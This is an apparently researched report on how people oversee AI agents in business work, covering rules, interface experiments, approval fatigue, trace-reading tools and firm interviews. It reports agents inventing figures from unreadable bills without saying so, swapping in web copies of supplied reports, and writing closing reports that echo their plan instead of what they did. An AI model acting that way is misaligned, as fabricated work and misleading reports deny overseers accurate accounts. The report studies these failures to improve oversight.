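| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |

Products for businesses were not clearly better than the rest. Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers of many of these products can monitor individual runs. On some platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of its agents. People set an agent's triggers and limits when they design it, but in six cases an event such as an incoming email could then start the finished agent, which could run without anyone involved. HubSpot requires approval for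 an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

These counts describe what companies had published by the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the products, and only four companies sent substantive corrections, so some features may exist without public documentation. A business customer can ask a supplier for more information and may get it under contract, but an outside website that an agent visits usually has no such contract.

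### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit duties, but they apply to "high-risk" systems. These would not normally include an agent that pays invoices, but would include one that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by certain EU product-safety laws, such as the one for lifts.

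Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people, monitor how the system operates and keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short. If a company kept its logs only that long and discovered the false bank details in the earlier example after seven months, it would already have deleted the evidence. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have.

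These articles assume that people oversee the system, but not that the process is built around human jobs. A company could remove the clerk's job and the screens and still comply, as long as competent people could understand and stop the system. The articles do require people within the process when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. The logs must then name the people who verified the result, and Article 14 generally requires two of them, so two AI agents with separate accounts would not count.

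Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends giving each agent an identity that can be traced to an accountable person or department, limiting which tools and data it can reach, and requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too readily, and advises organisations to check whether their human oversight works. Of the rules described here, it assumes the least about how the process is organised. It leaves organisations to decide where to put checkpoints, so it suits both rebuilt processes and drop-in agents.

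The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, was published in December 2025. It lists risks such as AI agents acting without human approval, exceeding their authority, and taking so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, where to keep a person in the loop and how to track what agents do. These remarks create no new rules, and the existing rules are written for people. FINRA's supervision rule requires firms to assign every registered person to a supervisor, and to have a registered principal, a licensed manager, review the firm's transactions and document the review in writing. A firm can therefore redesign the work beneath that manager, but can't replace the manager with an agent.

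The rules most relevant to the invoice come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Managers of US-listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The auditing standard, AS 2201, does not mention AI agents. Under it, auditors must check whether a control works as designed and whether "the person performing the control" has the authority and competence to do it well.

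AS 2201 also allows for controls that involve no person. It treats a fully automated control as generally less risky if the company has good controls over changes to its software, and it lets auditors rely on an earlier test if they can verify that the program has not changed. In practice, auditors often test such a control once, whereas they examine dozens of examples of a person's approvals. The matching rule in the rebuilt process is well suited to this kind of testing.

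An auditor can't test an approver agent quite as they would a person or a fixed program. The agent has no qualifications to assess, and unlike a fixed program it may treat two similar invoices differently, so a single test proves little. Its behaviour may also change when the supplier updates the model, even if the company has changed nothing. An auditor could sample its decisions, as they would a person's, but would need a new sample after each update. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by letting agents prepare payments while a person or a fixed rule releases them. If a person releases them, the company would still have to show that this person can recognise a bad payment prepared by an agent.

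## Experiments comparing how agents and people do the same work

People expect a drop-in agent to be easy to oversee partly because managers already know the job, but that knowledge helps only if the agent works roughly as a person would. Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues tested whether agents do this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), where the agents wrote programs for nearly every task. Other researchers have since given agents identical tasks through different interfaces, and their results suggest what a company would lose by choosing an interface to make oversight easier. These studies cover only the interface and the steps within a single task, and they don't compare different roles.

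### Turning 981 clicks into an outline

Wang and colleagues prepared 16 tasks to represent a large part of office work. They chose the tasks by studying what people in 287 US occupations do on computers and identifying five common skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance data and designing a company's web page. For each task, they hired three freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any software, including AI. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, each running on a different model. This produced 48 records of human work and 64 of agent work.

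Each record consisted of mouse and keyboard actions with screenshots. Even after the researchers merged repeated key presses and scrolls, human records averaged 981 actions and agent records 34, partly because an agent can type a whole file in one action. Both are hard to read, so the researchers developed a method they call workflow induction, which turns the raw actions into an outline.

Software first compares each screenshot with the next and cuts the record wherever the picture changes a great deal, for instance when someone moves from a browser to a code editor. This produces too many pieces, because zooming in on a page also changes the picture. An AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then joins neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose. For example, widening a column, putting the header in bold and adding borders become one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The model then groups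 small steps into larger ones, naming each group based on the names of the steps in it, until one group covers the whole task.

The model that produced the outlines also graded them. It judged that the actions fitted the step's name in 93% of human steps and 96% of agent steps, and that the step was distinct from its neighbours in 84% of human steps and 98% of agent steps. Because a model may score its own output too highly, the researchers also checked by hand. Their agreement with the model was substantial, at 0.64 and 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

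### The same steps by other means

In these outlines, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and the shared steps were in the same order 99.8% of the time. People who worked without AI shared 84.0% of their steps with each other, so agents resembled people about as closely as people resembled one another. This supports the expectation that an agent in a human job will do it in a recognisable way.

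The numbers are weaker support than they appear, because everyone had the same instructions. One task told workers to clean, analyse and visualise some data and then make slides. Anyone who followed those instructions would take those steps in that order. "Make slides" also covers both dragging boxes around in PowerPoint and writing a program that generates the file.

The resemblance mostly disappeared in the detailed steps. Agents used programs in 93.8% of cases, and their steps matched 34.9% of those of people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of those of people who did not. The general-purpose agents favored programs, as did the one designed mainly for coding. A manager could therefore ask such an agent whether it had reconciled the deliveries and get a meaningful answer, but would have to read code to see how it was doing the work, which most people who have managed invoice clerks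 have never had to do.

Doing the work with a program also removes a check that people make without noticing. Wang and colleagues observed that people who build something on screen can see it take shape, while those who produce it with a program have to open the result to check it. Proficient freelancers often did so. Someone watching a clerk work on screen can also see the work take shape, but can't when an agent writes a script instead.

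These were 2025 models, and their weak vision gave them a reason to avoid the screen. That reason matters less now. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies official results from a test of desktop tasks, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, working from screenshots and without writing code. Newer agents may use the screen more often, or they may keep writing programs because programs are faster. The 93.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a current agent works, and a company would learn more from its own agent's traces.

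### Invented bills

The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to see. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read them, so it made up plausible figures, did not mention this in its written reasoning, and delivered the spreadsheet. In another, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it had received, so it searched the web for other copies and used those.

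The outline did not expose the invented bills either. Wang and colleagues found that its steps often repeated the user's request. A step might read "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed" when the agent had made up five entries. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading summaries of their work, because the outline was easy to read but described work that had not happened. The agent's program would probably have revealed the invention, since the figures must have come from somewhere other than the pictures. But an approver who knew the clerk's job and could not read code would have had only the outline and a tidy spreadsheet to check.

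Following the human procedure more closely helped in this case. When the researchers gave the agent an outline of how a person had done the task, it extracted the data from one bill at a time, then combined it, and got the task right. The same approach failed on a data analysis task where the agent couldn't navigate the files, probably because it already had the steps but couldn't carry one of them out. Giving an agent a human job doesn't guarantee that it will follow the human order of steps, so a company that wants this might have to prescribe the order. Prescribed steps also give a reviewer an obvious place to look, such as the figures from the first bill.

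About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for a particular step worked 24.3% faster than those without it and kept most of their usual workflow. People who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7% slower, and their workflows matched those of unaided workers only 40.3% of the time, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging. Only a quarter of the AI users handed over the whole task, which is probably about three work records, and they may have been less skilled to begin with. At most, this is a hint that delegating a whole job to AI can turn the person into a reviewer even if nobody has redesigned anything.

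Checking the agents' work need not wipe out the savings. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, and the two versions of OpenHands cost $0.94 and $2.39. A company could use the more expensive version, spend about $22 per task on a person to check its work, and still pay no more than it would for a freelancer. That would have paid for enough of a reviewer's time to open a few of the bills.

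### One set of desktop tasks, two interfaces

A company may want to choose an agent's interface, since an agent left to itself may choose one that its manager can't follow. Ordinary benchmarks don't show how this would affect performance, because they test screen agents and command agents on different tasks. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same goals, starting files and automatic checks. One group of agents could only click, drag, scroll and type on the screen. The other group typed named commands as text at a command line, which leaves a record much like that of an API. To keep the comparison fair, the command-line agents could not write their own programs or edit files directly.

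The best screen agent passed every check on 59.1% of tasks, and the best command-line agent on 48.2%. But these two agents ran on different models, and the difference is much larger where the same model worked both ways:

| Model | By screen | By command line | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s and 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s and 249 s |
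| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s and 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% | 188 s |

Much of the gap came from the commands. Zhou and colleagues used a ready-made set called CLI-Anything, which lacked some of the commands the tasks required. After they added the missing commands, GPT-5.5's score rose to 69.3%. They describe this as an upper bound because they used the automatic checks to find the missing commands, and a company setting up an agent has no such checks.

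The better interface also depended on the work. GPT-5.5 using a command line did better than GPT-5.4 using a screen on text documents (64.1% against 51.3%), but worse on spreadsheets (47.2% against 61.1%) and much worse on web tasks (35.3% against 88.2%). A company that used one interface for every job in its accounts department would probably get worse results on some of them.

In a sample of 80 failed command-line runs, 93.8% failed mainly because a command was missing or did not work as documented. An agent could follow the documented procedure and still produce a faulty file, and an auditor who read only the commands would see nothing wrong. In 80 failed screen runs, the most common problem was a procedural mistake, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. A reviewer with time to look at the screenshots might spot a missing confirmation.

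*OpenComputer* (2026), the benchmark from which Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks, found a smaller gap between the two interfaces. On 343 tasks suited to both, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% using the screen and 67.2% using the command line. The gap may be smaller because the command-line agent could edit files directly and run scripts. However, an agent that edits a file directly also bypasses any checks and logs in the program that people use to open it, which makes its work harder to audit.

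The difference in speed was larger than the difference in success. Claude took 622 seconds per task by screen and 141 by command line. At those rates, 50 tasks a day would take more than eight and a half hours by screen and about two by command line, with roughly three more failures by command line. The trade-off also depends on the model, since GPT-5.4 took only 288 seconds by screen and passed 75.2%.

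Agents that work through the screen do worst when a task spans several applications. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested phone agents on 45 tasks chosen to favour commands, so the three command-line agents were expected to beat the three screen agents, and all of them did. No screen agent succeeded on more than 11% of the tasks that crossed between apps, apparently because each saw only one screenshot at a time and lost track of what it had seen earlier. Comparing an order, a delivery record and an invoice is this kind of task if each is in a different program.

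### What makes commands easy for an agent to use

An API can offer anything from a few badly described commands to a complete, well-documented set. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, studied this difference using old releases of software. They kept the agent, tasks and checks the same and changed only which release of an application the agent used through its API. They did not compare working through an API with working through the screen. Their 255 tasks covered six desktop applications, including a word processor, a slide editor and the mapping program QGIS.

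Agents did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and application, although nobody had designed these releases for AI agents. In QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 33% to 65%. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP in bands of equal width. With the old release, the agent had to work out 11 bands and build each one with a long series of poorly documented commands, and it failed after 33 rounds. With the new release, the agent could give the band width to a single command that created all the bands, and it succeeded in 11 rounds.

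Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to three properties. Discoverability means an agent can find the available commands and tell what they do. Granularity means a command matches a goal the user might have, so the agent doesn't have to combine smaller commands to achieve it. Observability means the agent can read back the result in the same terms it used to make the change. The first two improved over the years, but observability remained poor in every release.

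All three would plausibly also help an auditor, though the researchers tested only agents. A log with one line for "divide into equal bands" is easier to follow than one with dozens of low-level calls, provided the command's name is accurate. Observability matters most for the valve payment. If the accounting system has a command for reading a payment back, the agent can call it after entering PAY-9917, and the log will contain the stored quantity, which is better evidence than a reply of "OK".

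Wu and colleagues then built a tool that generates commands with these properties for existing software, and pairs commands that change something with commands that read it. On 368 tasks, the success rate was 68.5% with the applications' own programming interfaces, 72.3% with the tool's basic commands, and 74.5% with extra commands for whole goals. The basic commands also cut the text that the models had to process by about 73%, which lowers the running cost. CLI-Anything, the command set from the 440-task comparison, reached 17.4%, so that comparison is weaker evidence about command lines in general than its main results suggest. All of Wu and colleagues' scores are somewhat inflated because they counted a task as solved if any of three attempts passed, which an office can do only if it can tell which attempt was right.

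### When the scores are close

The most recent comparison found little difference between the interfaces. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave an agent the same model, inputs and operations through a screen and through an API. The scores, each out of 100 on its own measure, were within four points of each other:

| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
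| Moving through a 3D scene to a described place | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place by questioning a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking the part of an object to use, such as a handle | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

None of the four tasks is office work, and three depend heavily on looking at things, which might suit a screen. The researchers also built the screen software specifically for these tasks, with a control for each operation the agent needed, so an accounting program with menus added over 20 years would be a harder test.

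Aggarwal and Welleck cite a second, similar result from 2026. They say the strongest agents on ApprenticeBench, a benchmark from the company NeoCognition, did at least as well through screens as through APIs, but they give no scores. According to AI Engineer's *AI agents and specialized intelligence research*, NeoCognition develops agents meant to learn the workflows and constraints of their workplace, so it has a commercial interest in how such agents perform. The claim is plausible given the progress on desktop tasks, but it carries less weight than a matched test with published figures.

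All these interface tests measured whether agents completed their tasks, and some also measured time or cost. None measured how easily a person could supervise the work. They matter indirectly for oversight, because the smaller the difference in success rates between interfaces, the less a company gives up by choosing the one that is easier to check.

Suppose an accounts department handles 50 invoices a day, and a reviewer can check each one a minute faster (an invented figure) from an API agent's record than from screenshots, saving 50 minutes a day. If the API agent gets four more invoices in a hundred wrong, there are two extra failures a day, and the API is still the better choice as long as each takes less than 25 minutes to fix. With GPT-5.4's gap of almost 35 points on the 440 tasks, there would be about 17 extra failures a day, and each would have to take less than three minutes to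 fix. No realistic saving in review time could justify the API with a gap that large. This assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and a missed payment to a fraudster would change the result completely.

A company whose agents use structured commands can still have pictures of their work. In *ASIL* (2026), agents receive structured data and send back named actions, and the software also produces a picture of the application at each step for a person to look through afterwards. These pictures could make the work of structured agents much easier to follow. But they show the state of the software rather than the data the agent received, so a reviewer who wanted to know why an agent had paid for 100 valves would still need that data. The benchmark doesn't establish whether agents perform better with structured commands or with a screen, because in its main comparison only the structured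 agents got hints about what counted as success.

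## Experiments on people supervising agents

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of industrial plants get less practice as machines take over the routine work. They still have to step in when the machines fail, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge added that the operators of the time could draw on skills from running plants by hand, but their successors would not have those skills.

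The same could happen with a drop-in agent. Today's manager may once have paid invoices, but the next manager may have only approved an agent's payments. In a rebuilt process, people who handle only exceptions may rarely see an ordinary invoice, though they get practice at investigating.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the skills it requires. People who hand work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence or question an answer, so they get worse at both. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, because they approve its steps instead of taking part. The problem could then get worse, because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

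The research behind this argument offers stronger evidence of inattention than of loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues often cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 experienced developers. (Passi co-wrote both papers.) The developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Interviews can reveal such habits, but they can't show that anyone has become worse at the job. One of the studies cited on skill found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is only distant evidence about whether a supervisor would miss a wrong payment.

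*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) summarises a more relevant experiment by Balepur and colleagues. People with a coding agent did better at first but understood the code less well, and most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. They had missed the chance to learn how that particular code worked, which a supervisor would need to know, but this doesn't mean they had become worse programmers. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 were concerned about losing their understanding of the code.

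### Checking only the result

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how many errors people catch in an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participants decided when it was ready to hand over. In two tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not detect. Two others had errors that the checks did detect, and the remaining two had none. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

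Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, though some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory check, but they often chose the wrong check. For example, one program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 cases, people ran only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

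Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's view that a supervisor should be able to do the job.

Feedback probably helped too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. So people don't necessarily get worse at supervising agents as they do it, at least over one session in which they find out what they missed. However, an approver who releases a wrong payment may not hear about it for months.

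A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

In everyday use, people may read only the agent's closing report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with the action logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. Reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Reports left out about as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so a reader could not tell from the amount of detail that something had gone wrong. This is a larger problem than the omissions themselves, since a summary is supposed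 to leave things out. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

### Following familiar steps

A trace of an agent's steps gives a supervisor much more information than a closing report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people check traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's price and had estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three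 found the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
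|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which comes closest to watching familiar steps. Several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A drop-in agent could mislead an invoice approver in the same way. If it opens the order, delivery record and payment form as a clerk would, the approver may not notice that the delivery record is from last month.

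The comparison is rough because people judged only 23 wrong answers with each summary and the questions differed. The specification also took longer to check. Familiar steps had some value, since a few participants became suspicious when the agent took a route they would not have taken. Others felt lost with the specification because it showed so little of the process.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary display with a design that linked a specification to the full trace. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% with the new design. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came entirely from people rejecting two fewer correct answers. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new design, but when they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake (4.8 on a seven-point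 scale, compared with 3.6). The design put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent appeared to have met, even if the agent was wrong about it.

These participants knew they were looking for mistakes and spent almost four minutes on each answer, but they still missed nearly half of the wrong ones. The invoice approver in the earlier example has only 72 seconds for each payment. Invoices are simpler than these questions, but the 80% catch rate in that example may still be optimistic, and the perfect checks in Demirer and colleagues' economic model certainly are.

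### Approving a plan or stopping along the way

A person can also intervene before the agent starts, by approving its plan. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of sharing control with an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but those strategies were much less helpful for stopping a problematic action once it was visible. An approver who reads "compare the invoice with the delivery record" can agree that this is the right step, but can't tell whether the agent will open the right record.

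Another option is to have people confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. In an experiment that Changkun describes in a blog post, tasks took 13.5% less time this way, and 81% of the participants preferred it. In *Hedwig*'s survey, 11 of the 21 experienced users also wanted to check in at key milestones.

This result poses a problem for the theory that a single check at the end of an AI chain saves labour. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a failed attempt adds only the time for another check, because the AI starts again for free. In practice, a person may have to find where the agent went wrong, correct it and wait while it redoes everything after that point. Earlier mistakes leave more to redo, so an intermediate checkpoint can save more time than it takes, even without counting the errors it prevents.

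### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many of these requests that they approve them without reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Someone who keeps approving requests may therefore be tired or rushed rather than more trusting of the agent. This is a problem for tools that use past approvals to decide what to allow.

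The requests are often hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show what share of bad requests people approve.

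*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people for approval more often can make a system less safe. A reviewer who gets five requests a day reads each one, but a reviewer who gets 500 may approve a malicious one out of habit. The paper's model assumes this decline in attention; the paper did not measure it. It did measure how much reviewers agreed on the risk of 125 agent actions, and found only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect). Companies that want to ask people only about risky actions will therefore struggle to agree on which actions those are.

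A company can't tell from its approval rate alone whether an approver is fatigued. If an agent gets 98% of payments right, a perfectly alert approver will release 98% of them, and an approver who reads nothing will release 100%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approvals stay the same, and planting known errors, called canaries, to see whether the reviewer notices. One small round of canaries would give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a company planted 20 wrong invoices and the approver stopped 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

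Counting clicks and keystrokes would be a worse measure. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a silent defect, and 43% when they missed it. A company that rewarded visible activity might discourage the reading and thinking that help people catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that any such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

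The rebuilt invoice process has an advantage here, because it sends the approver four exceptions a day instead of 50 payments. But if nearly all the exceptions turn out to be harmless, such as a delivery that the warehouse recorded a day late, the approver may also get used to releasing them without looking.

### Tools for reading long runs

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only 25% of the steps contained anything needed to verify the answer. The rest were navigation, dead ends and failed attempts. Their tool picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. A user can then see, for instance, that the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, and correct the search on the spot.

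HANSEL found 86% of the relevant pages, so it could still leave out the one with the mistake. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort of checking. However, this comparison covered only the tasks participants completed correctly, and the tasks they got wrong matter more for oversight.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that sorts a long agent run into activities, a timeline, files and commands. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the new display, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing one. One participant's score of 50% with the existing display accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The participants also knew what they were looking for and had guidance on where to find it, whereas a supervisor has to notice an error that nobody has mentioned.

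A company can also change the software to suit both agents and people. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) compared pairs of similar interfaces. In the modified versions, important information stayed visible, controls stayed in the same place, and each step had explicit buttons for going forward or back. Agents' success rates rose by up to 46 percentage points on some tasks, and tests with people found no observable loss of usability.

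A company may therefore be able to help its agents without making the screens worse for its staff. The changes might also help people catch an agent's mistakes, which is a separate task from using the screen. A warning that stays on the screen will appear in the agent's next screenshot, where a reviewer can find it.

### Replacing the person who watches

Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary. But in reply to the objection that better tools will mean nobody has to watch agents all day, they say that explanations can make people trust a system more than they should. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study supports this reply, since the better display raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors.

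AI reviewers could take over some of the checking. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a second model compares the finished work with the task's requirements and sends it back to the agent if something is missing. In one test, a single review raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, but that rate measured only whether the agent had produced 15 required files, not whether their contents were right. A reviewing model may also share the agent's mistakes, as an approver agent can. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that in commercial products, an AI reviewer is often the only alternative to asking the user, and that the user may have little or no control over the reviewer.

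*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests AI monitors on the more modest task of finding important choices that an agent made without telling the user, and pointing to evidence the user can check. In the aquarium task, a good monitor would have flagged the estimated price and left the decision to the person.

People may also supervise AI better if they don't try to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline cases. These were design workshops, so they show what participants found useful but didn't measure how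 many errors each approach caught.

A reviewer can also check a random sample. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single bad output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks so that the company can correct the system. Sampling suits systemic oversight. Suppose an agent handles 12,500 invoices a year and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 5% will see about 52 invoices a month, about one of them wrong. If the agent's error rate triples, the sample will contain about three wrong invoices, which is easy to dismiss as chance. Meanwhile, 95% of the wrong payments will go out without anyone looking at them.

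Sampling can therefore show over several months how reliable an agent is, but to stop individual bad payments the company needs another control, such as a matching rule or a person who checks large payments. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly treats setting limits in advance, watching live and auditing afterwards as all necessary, because each has its own weaknesses.

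### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares supervision of a drop-in agent with supervision of a redesigned process while keeping the task and the model the same. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they varied how people shared control with an agent and did not redesign the process around it.

A direct test could use the invoice example. One group of approvers would review every payment from an agent in the clerk's job, and another would handle the exceptions from a matching rule, with the same model reading the invoices for both groups. The researchers would plant the same errors in both arrangements and give the approvers the same total time. They would count the wrong payments that went out and the correct ones that the approvers held up, then ask the approvers to explain what had happened in a few disputed cases. They would also need to count the errors that the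 rule stopped by itself, because otherwise they could credit the approvers with errors that the software caught.

Such a test would have to be larger than most existing ones. Researchers would need about 100 planted errors in each arrangement to tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards, and more if the same people reviewed many of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study had 24 wrong answers for each display. The test would also have to last months, since the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge would not show up in an afternoon.

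## What studies of firms show about redesign and review

Studies of firms cover months of real work, while most experiments last no more than a few hours. But firms change many things at once, and nobody knows how many errors got through, whereas researchers running an experiment can plant an error and record who catches it. Some of the firm studies use logs of what people did, and others use interviews with managers. They examine roles and the order of steps, but none compares interfaces.

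### What Anthropic's customers said

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude and collected nearly 300 examples of AI use. They compared how much each use had changed the organisation with how much value it had brought. The uses that changed the organisation least were aids for making presentations or querying data, which left everyone's job as it was. In the uses that changed it most, companies had created new roles, rebuilt their approval procedures, or shrunk or rebuilt whole departments around the model.

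The uses of AI that required the most change brought the most value, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech article about the study. About 55% of uses had raised output or quality, and about 19% had so far brought no business value. One reason small changes bring so little value, according to an operations director at a hospitality services company, is that an individual has no authority to change how the work is done. For example, an employee with an AI assistant can draft a request faster but can't remove the three signatures it needs.

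This doesn't show that redesign created the value. A company is more likely to reorganise around a use of AI that already looks promising, and a manager who has rebuilt a department has a motive to call the result a success. The value in question is also business value, so a redesign could create it and still leave nobody able to explain a particular decision.

The interviews are more informative about checking. The news site The Decoder counted the obstacles in Anthropic's published chart, and AI Founders reports the totals. The most common obstacle was too much AI output to check, with 49 mentions, followed by resistance from employees (43) and the need for expert review and testing (42). Regulation had only four. These are counts of complaints, so they don't measure how long the review queues were.

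In about 5% of uses, or roughly 15 cases, checking took up all the time that AI saved. This share may understate the problem, because a company that skipped the checks would have kept the time it saved and not been counted.

AI Founders argues that a better model will lengthen the review queue by producing more work. That is true only if each piece still needs as much checking and the company wants all the extra work. A company could instead use a better model to produce the same number of invoices with fewer errors, though most of the benefits that customers described came from producing more or better work.

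### Work passed on to someone else

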